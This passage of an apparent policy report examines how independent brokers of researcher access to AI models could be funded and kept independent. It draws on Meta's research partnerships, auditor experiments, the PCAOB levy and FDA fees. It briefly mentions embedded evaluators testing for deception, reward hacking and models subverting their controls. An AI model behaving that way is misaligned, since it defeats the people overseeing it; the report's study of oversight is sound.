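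The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is decent evidence that it was an honest mistake. The repeated study covers only one use of the data, and the error may have affected other uses more. More worryingly, the original study contained a clue. When its team applied similar restrictions to the Nielsen sample, they got 7%, against 10% in Facebook's data. The independent Nielsen data let them see this gap, but they could not look inside Facebook to find its cause. The European advisers had asked for independent auditors of platform data in December 2019, 21 months before the disclosure.

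### Independence by permission

Facebook's next big project with academics studied the effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 US election. Social Science One helped start it, and the project's outside scholars already had ties to that network. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, paid for the study, but the outside academics refused any money from the company. They also asked Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe. He sat through more than 500 hours of meetings, interviewed 41 people and read the project's internal documents. He described what he saw in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

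Meta let the academics do things that outsiders otherwise could not. They could pay some users to leave Facebook or Instagram, or show some a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. They could also survey users repeatedly and link the answers to other data. The academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers, and they had the final say in their frequent disagreements with Meta's researchers about methods. Michael Wagner concluded that the work was rigorous and trustworthy.

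He still thought nobody should copy the arrangement, because it was "independence by permission". Meta could refuse anything on legal or privacy grounds. It did not let the academics handle raw data on individual users, so they checked Meta's code and watched its researchers run analyses over a shared screen. It also would not test new platform designs that the academics had devised.

Former employees told Michael Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that a different kind of network data would have been available and that another team on the project was using it. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

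He had the same difficulty with the order of publication. Meta recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and its researchers told him that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook had not done much harm to politics. Experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, so the academics had their own good reasons to agree. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, claimed that the papers added to the evidence that the platforms do not cause serious harm. *Science* objected to this interpretation, and Michael Wagner agreed with the journal. The academics had at least stopped Meta from releasing Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

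A new dispute began in September 2024, when five social scientists wrote to *Science* about the study of how Facebook's algorithm affects the misinformation that users see. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) explains that the study did not account for 63 emergency changes Facebook made to its news feed around the election, partly to slow the spread of claims about voter fraud. A leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol describes 12 of the changes. Some demoted posts that Facebook's software judged likely to be hate speech or incitement. Facebook dropped several of them within weeks of the election, then brought them back after the attack.

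The experiment could still fairly compare the two feeds as they were in those months. But if the emergency changes removed a lot of misinformation from the algorithm's feed, the study would make the ordinary algorithm look better than it is. The researchers stand by their results and note that they had warned against simple readings. Outsiders cannot resolve the dispute without the full list of changes and dates. Meta gave that list to the committee, which did not publish it. Jackson adds that Meta ran no such partnership for the 2024 election, so the permission had also expired.

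### The Meta Content Library

Meta now offers researchers the Meta Content Library, an archive of public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. At first ICPSR, a member-governed research archive at the University of Michigan, decided who could use it. Under the 2024 version of Meta's *Get access* rules, ICPSR assessed applicants and told Meta whom it had approved.

On 8 December 2025 Meta moved applications to a portal that it runs itself, but gave the reviewing to CASD, a French centre for secure access to data. The current version of Meta's *Get access* allows two to three weeks for CASD's review and another two to three weeks for Meta's processing. It also states that Meta will not ask to see manuscripts before publication if they are based only on the library.

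Meta (2025) said it had built the portal in response to feedback from researchers and data experts, to improve support for applicants. It praised CASD's expertise and thanked the Michigan team, but did not explain why it had changed reviewers. Eleven days later it also paused applications for a separate advertising dataset, for which ICPSR had been the reviewer. CASD may be as independent as ICPSR, but a reviewer has little security if the company it reviews for can replace it without giving a reason.

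Researchers who want to analyse the library with their own code must do so in a secure enclave. They can choose between one run by ICPSR's Social Media Archive (SOMAR) and one run by Meta, but a team can only use one of them. Meta's *Secure computing platforms* compares the two:

| | SOMAR's enclave | Meta's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Price per team from 2026 | $371 a month, plus $1,000 to set up a new project | Free |
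| Data available | The whole library | The whole library |
| Taking results out | Staff check everything and can approve tables and summary statistics | Automatic for code and charts, but not for tables or summary statistics |
| Posts that users have since deleted | Researchers remove them every 180 days | Meta clears researchers' output and local files every month |

The deletion rules do not apply to approved research on systemic risks in the EU, and Meta planned to add a review process for other kinds of output in early 2026.

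A new team would pay SOMAR $5,452 in its first year ($1,000 + 12 × $371). SOMAR's *FAQ* attributes the charges to the cost of computing, storage, security and staff, all of which were free to users until the end of 2025. The price seems reasonable for a secure facility, but Meta's enclave is free. SOMAR's has clear advantages for anyone who needs to publish a table, yet a student without a grant will probably choose Meta's and then study the company on a system that the company controls. Meta could therefore draw researchers away from the independent route by making its own cheaper, without closing the independent one.

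### What carries over to AI models

Social Science One's privacy problems apply to AI research mainly when researchers want usage logs, which contain private conversations. Researchers who send prompts to a model or read its internal activations don't usually handle customers' records, so GDPR and differential privacy matter much less for their work. A broker that wants to offer logs should expect the same arguments that King and Persily had, and should settle the legal basis and the privacy method before it promises a release date.

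For other kinds of access, a developer could cite security as Facebook cited privacy. Security is a real concern, but a developer can also use it as an excuse, and outsiders struggle to tell the difference. The European advisers' remedy would work here too. A developer that refuses access on security grounds could be required to describe the danger in writing to an independent engineer bound by confidentiality.

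Facebook also had to build new systems before it could share anything. AI developers have a weaker excuse for delaying queries, which they already sell to the public, but a much stronger one for delaying access to a model's internals. A broker could therefore start with queries and hold back grants for projects that need internals until that access works. Its agreement should also penalize the developer for delays, for example with a fee for each late month, because the foundations' conditions penalized only Social Science One.

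A close parallel to the missing users in AI is the risk that researchers get a slightly different model from the one the public uses. For a released model, a broker can send the same prompts through the public product and its own channel, and investigate if the answers differ systematically. The Nielsen sample allowed roughly this kind of check on Facebook's data. An unreleased model has no public version to compare, so the broker would need an auditor inside the company.

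The problem with the emergency feed changes applies almost exactly to research on AI models, because developers also adjust models and filters while people are studying them. An access agreement should require the developer to record every change made during a study and disclose it to the researchers, even if they did not know to ask about it.

AI researchers do have one advantage over those who relied on Facebook, because several companies build advanced models, while only Facebook had its data. A broker that loses access to one developer's models can still support research on how language models behave in general. But it can't use another company's model to find out whether a particular chatbot deceives its users. Dependence on a developer is therefore worst for studies of that developer's own products, which it has the most reason to obstruct.

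## When developers pay voluntarily

Facebook did not pay the scholars in Social Science One, but it still decided when they got their data. A developer that also paid a broker's bills would have a second way to influence it. Developers already pay for some outside research on their models, in cash or in kind, though no law requires it. They use four arrangements, which differ in who picks the recipient and who can stop the payments.

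| Arrangement | Who chooses the recipient | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| A developer hires a reviewer | The developer | The developer, by not renewing the contract |
| A developer gives free access or credits | The developer, or a body it appoints | The developer |
| Several developers pay into a shared fund | The fund's administrator, within topics the contributors accept | Each developer, for its own share |
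| A developer endows a trust | The trustees | Nobody, for money already paid; the developer, for any further payment |

Hiring the broker gives the developer the most power. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. This gave the agencies a reason to be generous, and investors trusted top ratings on securities backed by risky mortgages. A broker that depended on developers' fees would face the same pressure if those developers could switch brokers.

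Free access can create a conflict of interest even though no cash changes hands. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The developer also decides how much access to give. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

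A shared fund makes the recipient less dependent on any one company. If four developers each pay a quarter of a broker's budget, the broker loses 25% when one leaves. If one of them pays 70%, the fund gives the broker little more independence than a contract with that company would. Who judges the work also matters. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees evaluate projects independently of the sponsors and of each other, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. A broker could copy this by having one panel choose the studies and another review the results.

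Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's content moderation decisions, through a trust. It put in $130 million to cover six years, and the trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back. The trust's legal entity holds the contracts with Board members, and trustees who serve fixed terms must agree before anyone ends a member's contract. Meta therefore cannot dismiss a member on its own over an unwelcome ruling.

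Meta can still decline to pay more. $130 million over six years comes to about $21.7 million a year, and a trust that spent only 4% of its capital annually would need about $540 million to pay out that much indefinitely. Meta instead tops up the Oversight Board's trust periodically, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that the Board relies wholly on the company to keep doing so. Meta's leverage over the Board therefore grows as the money runs down. A broker's trust would do better to fix the date of each payment years before the previous one is spent. Even then, the developer could refuse to open its models to researchers.

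### Whether the payer changes the findings

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these rules for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. For two years, the 233 had the following system:

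- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if the back-checks showed that their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the back-checks put the share at 59%. Many auditors had simply written down figures just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest plants. That is a modest change, but the reform changed only the auditing.

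The experiment doesn't show which of the changes worked, because the same factories got all of them. The back-checks may have produced the whole improvement, since an auditor who expects someone to repeat the measurement has a reason to be honest whoever pays. But they might have failed if auditors had still feared losing clients. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 groups, with only about 30 factories in each. The accuracy bonus started a year later, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect, because by the second year everyone also had more experience with the new system. The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that pooled payment keeps reviewers honest.

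Brokering also differs from the Gujarat audits in two ways. The law required the factories to accept an audit, but a developer that takes part voluntarily can reject a reviewer it doesn't like, so random assignment works only if the developer has agreed to it in advance. Second, engineers can check an audit by measuring the chimney's emissions again, but no measurement can show whether a broker was right to refuse a proposal. The nearest equivalent would be to send a random sample of refusals to a second panel without telling it what the broker decided.

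Medicine provides much more data, but no experiment of this kind. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reported favourable results on effectiveness, one would expect about 64% of company-sponsored studies to do so.

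Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap, because the company-sponsored studies were more often properly blinded, meaning that participants and staff didn't know who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of the other studies. A likely explanation for the rest of the gap is that a sponsor can choose a question likely to favor its product, for instance by comparing its drug to a weak rival. That would matter a great deal for a broker, because each study it supports could be sound while the studies together avoided questions that are awkward for developers.

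However, the studies in the review were not assigned their sponsors at random, and companies may run trials mainly on products they already expect to succeed. Sponsors also often design the trials they pay for and hold the data, so the figures, like the Gujarat results, don't isolate the effect of money. On harms, the review combined only four papers, and the estimate (1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93) was too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

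### Money from AI developers

The best-known dispute over developer funding in AI concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper at the same time.

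In January 2025 a contractor complained online that mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Epoch withheld some solutions so that it could check results independently.

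None of this shows that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch biased its work. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, well below OpenAI's figure. The gap may have had innocent explanations, such as a different version of the model, more computing power in OpenAI's test or changes to the problem set. Epoch deserves credit for publishing an awkward result about a company that had funded it. Its mistake was to accept secrecy about who was paying. A broker should refuse any secrecy clause and name its funders before it asks researchers to contribute.

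The AI Safety Fund has more than $10 million from philanthropic donors and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In May 2026 the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page named a separate organisation, Meridian Prime, as the fund's independent administrator. The fund remains close to the industry, because its mission follows the Forum's mandate and the Forum presents it as its own initiative. The most recent call for proposals on the page had closed in January 2025. Researchers could register their interest in future rounds, but the page gave no date for one. An independent administrator can keep companies from choosing who receives grants, but it can't keep awarding them unless donors keep contributing.

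METR took no payment from OpenAI for helping investigate the Hugging Face break-in (CNBC, 2026). It could afford this because donors had promised it about $71 million over the preceding six months. Refusing the money removed one reason to doubt the report, but did not change the limits OpenAI had set on the investigation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had so much to read in their six days on site that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

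### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, with access close to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Within days Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and whether its models behave in line with human values.

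Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work. CNBC quoted Anthropic as saying that there is no settled system for paying independent evaluators and that, in the long term, "funding should come from pooled or government sources." Anthropic's admission that its own arrangement should be temporary is fairly good evidence that the arrangement has a problem. Accenture also has a separate partnership with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in other companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention this possible conflict of interest.

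Financial auditing has a similar history. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. American law has since barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want the same rule for AI evaluators. The rule would also suit a broker, which shouldn't sell advice to a developer while deciding who may study that developer's models.

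OpenAI announced its contracts with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff were to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task). Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for deletions of confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

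In return, Transluce can publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Unlike readers of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, Transluce's readers should at least learn where the gaps are.

The other contracts vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The blogger thezvi quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if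 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role looks closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

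Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. If an employee outside an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

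The pilots give outsiders more than they had before, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. But Altman's pledge had shrunk considerably within about nine weeks, and the assessors had no contractual or legal right to insist on the original promise. Payment had little to do with this, since Transluce would have faced the same limits if it had charged a fee.

### The October dismissals

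In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean he was accused of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he pointed out that talking to METR was his job, and said he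 believed the real cause was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email, which she said she had once needed for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described in their open letter. OpenAI told NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company agreed with the letter's recommendations,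 including continued work with outside researchers, and signed the November contracts.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and METR declined to comment. Both could be partly true, since an employee might breach a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an investigation. Either way, other employees now have a reason to tell outsiders less, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

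A broker would depend on people in Korbak's position, who know what exists and can explain it. The broker's agreement with a developer should therefore list what those employees may share and name someone who can quickly approve anything else. The developer should also promise not to punish anyone for sharing the listed information. Apollo's approved list of contacts restricts the assessors, but it may also protect the employees on it.

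### The case for taking the money

One argument for voluntary funding is speed. Anthropic had a partner within days of Amodei's pledge, and OpenAI had four contracts in about nine weeks. Laws take longer. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring annual independent audits of large developers, but the audits don't start until 2028. California's new framework for licensing evaluators, passed in September, doesn't require any developer to use one. A broker that waited for a law might miss several generations of models.

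This premise has a weakness, because signing an agreement quickly does not guarantee quick access, as the researchers in Social Science One found. Voluntary testing can also be too fast, as SecureBio's four days of testing show. Donors can pay quickly too, as METR's did.

Supporters can also argue that developers know their models best and that few outsiders are qualified to study the internals. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary skill has probably crossed paths with the companies during their career. That is true, but it justifies consulting developers and hiring their former employees, not letting developers choose who gets paid. A broker funded entirely by others could still ask developers' engineers for advice. These ties also make independent money more important. METR has disclosed that it shares a building with some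 AI company employees and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with other AI company employees. A broker with similar ties would have little independence if the companies also paid its salaries.

The last premise is that voluntary payment needs no statute, so it is the only option where a legislature won't act. Koivula and Tlaie offer a hopeful precedent. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. Industry thus funded a respected inspector without waiting for the state. But the association also insured the boilers, so it stood to lose money when an inspector missed a fault. A broker funded by AI developers' contributions would lose no money if it turned down an important study and a model later did harm, and the developer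 may have welcomed the refusal.

Without a law, developers also keep more bargaining power than evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. A compulsory pooled fund would change that, but a broker may have to open before one exists. It could then accept voluntary money on stricter terms. Developers would pay several years in advance into a trust whose trustees they don't appoint, no single developer would supply more than about a quarter of the budget, and the broker would publish every contract. The access agreement should be separate from the funding agreement and have its own end date, so that a developer unhappy with a study could not cut off both at once.

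## Levies and user fees

A developer that funds a broker voluntarily can stop at any time. A legislature could prevent this by imposing a levy, a compulsory charge, set by rule, that developers pay to fund the broker whether or not they use it. Only those who use the broker pay a user fee. They could be developers whose models researchers are studying or researchers who apply for access.

User fees are a poor way to fund a broker. If a developer paid for each project on its models, it would have a reason to accept few. A levy costs the developer the same however many researchers it lets in. Researchers can't cover the broker's costs either. A broker that spent $30 million a year on 100 projects would need $300,000 from each, and the teams with the least money would drop out first. A modest charge for computing, like the monthly price of SOMAR's enclave, can discourage waste but won't fund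 the broker.

### The rules a levy needs

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines the auditors of American public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal, and gave it a levy called the accounting support fee. The fee's rules, given in the U.S. Code and PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, cover most of the choices a broker's levy would involve.

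| Choice | PCAOB | A possible rule for a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Public companies worth over $75 million and investment funds worth over $500 million | Developers above a revenue threshold |
| Formula | Divide the budget in proportion to market value | Divide the budget in proportion to audited revenue |
| Who collects | The PCAOB itself | A separate fund administrator |
| Who approves the budget | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), every year | A public body that does not also appoint the broker's board |
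| Ring-fencing | Receipts are not public money and need no vote in Congress | The same, plus a reserve |
| Non-payment | 6% interest, and the company's auditor may not sign a clean opinion | Interest, and no new government contracts until the developer pays |

The penalty works because a public company can hardly do without a clean audit. A company that disputes its category or the calculation can petition the PCAOB within 60 days, and its auditor can keep working while the petition is pending. The PCAOB's fines fund scholarships for accounting students, so the board doesn't profit from them. A broker could similarly spend a developer's fines for late access on the researchers left waiting.

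The PCAOB gets most of its money from companies it doesn't inspect, but a broker's levy would fall on the developers whose refusals the broker has to challenge. The audit firms' clients pay the PCAOB's levy, and the firms pay a user fee when they register. That fee runs from $500 to $390,000 depending on how many public companies a firm audits, according to the PCAOB's *Application Fees*.

The formula also determines who bears the risk of a bad year. The PCAOB sets its budget first and then divides it among the companies that fund it, so if one company disappears, the others pay a little more. The alternative is to charge a fixed rate, such as 0.02% of revenue, so that the broker's budget grows and shrinks with the industry.

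Every possible base for the charge has a gap. A charge on revenue misses a company that has a dangerous model but no revenue, and a charge on capital spending misses developers that rent their computers. A charge per model is hard to apply because models change constantly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating companies instead of models for this reason, which also applies to a levy. Audited revenue from AI is probably the least bad base, with a flat minimum payment for any developer that trains a model above some size.

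### A $30 million broker with two payers

Suppose a broker costs $30 million a year and only OpenAI and Anthropic pay for it, in proportion to revenue. Axios reported in late September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are unaudited run rates, which extrapolate a short recent period to a full year, and the two companies may not count revenue in the same way.

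The two companies' combined revenue is $135 billion, so raising the $30 million budget would take a rate of about 0.022%, or 22 cents per $1,000 of revenue. The companies bring in $30 million about every two hours.

Now add three invented smaller developers and exempt any company with revenue under $500 million:

| Payer | Annual revenue | Bill with two payers | Bill with smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
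| OpenAI | $70 billion | $15.6 million | $14.9 million |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $14.4 million | $13.8 million |
| Developer C | $5 billion | | $1.06 million |
| Developer D | $1 billion | | $0.21 million |
| Developer E | $100 million | | Exempt |
| Rate | | 0.022% | 0.021% |

The exemption costs the broker only about $21,000, the amount Developer E would have paid. But adding smaller companies barely spreads the cost, since OpenAI and Anthropic still pay 96% of the budget. The PCAOB draws on far more companies. It notified more than 8,500 in its first round of billing, and the 1,000 largest together paid 87%, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*. Nearly two-thirds of the companies owed $1,000 or less.

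If OpenAI dropped out of the levy, perhaps by winning an exemption, a budget-first formula would raise Anthropic's bill to about $27.5 million. A fixed rate of 0.021% would instead leave the broker with about $15 million, half of what it needs. The budget-first formula protects the broker better, and even the higher bill would be only 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue.

Capping each payer's share to limit dependence on any one of them does not work with so few companies. If no company could pay more than a quarter, the four paying developers would owe $7.5 million each. That is 0.75% of Developer D's revenue, about 35 times the ordinary rate. A quarter is a sensible limit for voluntary contributions, which a company can withdraw, but applying it to a levy would mean raising the rest of the money from public funds or donors.

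The example also shows why the bill should rest on audited accounts for the previous year. In mid-August, press reports had put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion. At that figure OpenAI would owe $11.4 million of the two-payer budget and Anthropic $18.6 million, so relying on a newer press report would shift about $4 million from one competitor's bill to the other's. Google and Microsoft are harder to charge because AI is only part of their much larger businesses. Charging them on total revenue would make them the biggest payers, while charging them on AI revenue would require rules for how much of a search engine's income counts as AI.

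### What happened to the PCAOB

The PCAOB continued to collect its levy, but the money did not protect the board from the government. In July 2025 its chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. She had begun a new term only nine months earlier, according to *Chair Williams to Depart PCAOB July 22* (2025). "I serve at the pleasure of the Commission," she told Accounting Today in *Erica Williams hopes to see PCAOB continue its work*. The 2002 law had allowed the SEC to remove board members only for specific misconduct, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010.

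In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at the audit firm EY, and three other members, one of them from the White House budget office (SEC, 2026). Board members serve staggered terms to prevent the SEC from replacing them all at once, but it replaced four of the five within about six months.

The SEC also used its power over the budget to cut board members' pay. The board had proposed a 20% cut, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026), but the SEC approved cuts of 52% for the chair and 42% for the other members. The SEC (2026) announced that the total budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million and the levy by 18.4% to $306 million. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*, the staff was expected to shrink from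 864 to 817, and the overall reduction was not a major cut.

Ring-fencing was also partial. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) records that the White House budget office applied automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, although its receipts are legally not public money. For 2026 the cuts held back 5.7% of the budget, or $20.6 million. The board gets the money a year later, so the cut is closer to a delay than a loss. The board's budget needs no vote in Congress, but the SEC's comments on the draft arrived late because the SEC's own appropriations had lapsed.

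The PCAOB came closest to abolition on 22 May 2025, when the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have closed it and moved its work to the SEC within a year (TXCPA, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025). A Senate draft would also have barred the SEC from using its transaction fees to pay for the extra staff (Bloomberg Government, *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees*, 2025).

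In June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the plan to abolish the PCAOB broke the Byrd Rule, which keeps measures without a real budgetary purpose out of fast-track budget bills. Those bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, had argued that abolishing a board funded by its own fees would not reduce the deficit. Funding from outside the federal budget may therefore have helped the PCAOB survive, but an ordinary bill could still abolish it.

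Some of this looks like capture by the audit firms. Bloomberg Law reported that Williams had angered them with tougher oversight. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reported that the number of enforcement actions fell in 2025. Under Logothetis, the board has announced an overhaul of inspections, and *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. But nobody has shown that the firms caused any of this, which Carpenter and Moss would require before calling it capture. The administration's general preference for lighter regulation would explain the events equally well, and Bloomberg Law counted this as the third swing in the board's leadership and priorities since 2017. Williams was also in charge for more than half of 2025, the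 year enforcement actions fell.

The weak point for a broker is that one body appoints the board, can remove its members and approves the budget every year. A law could divide these powers. It could also require multi-year budgets and carry the old budget forward, adjusted for inflation, if the approving body missed its deadline.

### Fees that the payers negotiate

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of their clinical trials, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. Companies pay once when they apply for approval and annually for products already on the market, so the system is part user fee and part levy. Fees of all kinds now supply a little under half of the FDA's budget and well over half of its spending on human drugs.

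The law expires every five years, and the current version runs until September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what it will do in return for the fees. The resulting commitments include deadlines, typically ten months for an ordinary new drug and six for an urgent one. The companies can't choose their reviewer or refuse to pay, but they help set the agency's priorities, and the agency would lose much of its staff if the law lapsed.

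In a 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff challenged the data, and the finding is still disputed. Even if it is right, the deadlines may not be the cause, because drugs that take that long to review may be harder cases. The finding is also about deadlines rather than fees, and a deadline could do the same harm in an agency funded entirely by taxes.

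A broker would benefit from some deadlines, such as a limit on how long a developer may take to review a paper. But developers might use each renewal of the law to bargain for other deadlines, for instance a maximum length for any study of an unreleased model. Evaluators already complain about being rushed. The law should therefore have no expiry date, or else it should give researchers a formal place in the negotiations and require every draft to be published.

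### Sharing the bill with the government

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each provide roughly half of the Health Effects Institute's core funding. Their contributions are voluntary, so they are not a levy, but the institute has done work very similar to brokering.

In 1993 Harvard researchers published the Six Cities study, which had followed about 8,000 American adults and found higher death rates in cities with more fine particles in the air. When the environmental agency relied on the study to propose stricter limits, industry groups demanded the underlying data. The researchers refused because they had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard then asked the institute to arrange an independent check. The institute selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which examined the confidential records and analysed them in many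 other ways. The team's 2000 report largely confirmed the original result.

This case is encouraging for a broker. Two sides that didn't trust each other accepted an outside team because an institution they both funded, rather than either side, had chosen it. But the Harvard researchers wanted the check and willingly handed over the data, whereas a developer may not want to be checked or to share data. This is also only one case, and it is famous because it went well.

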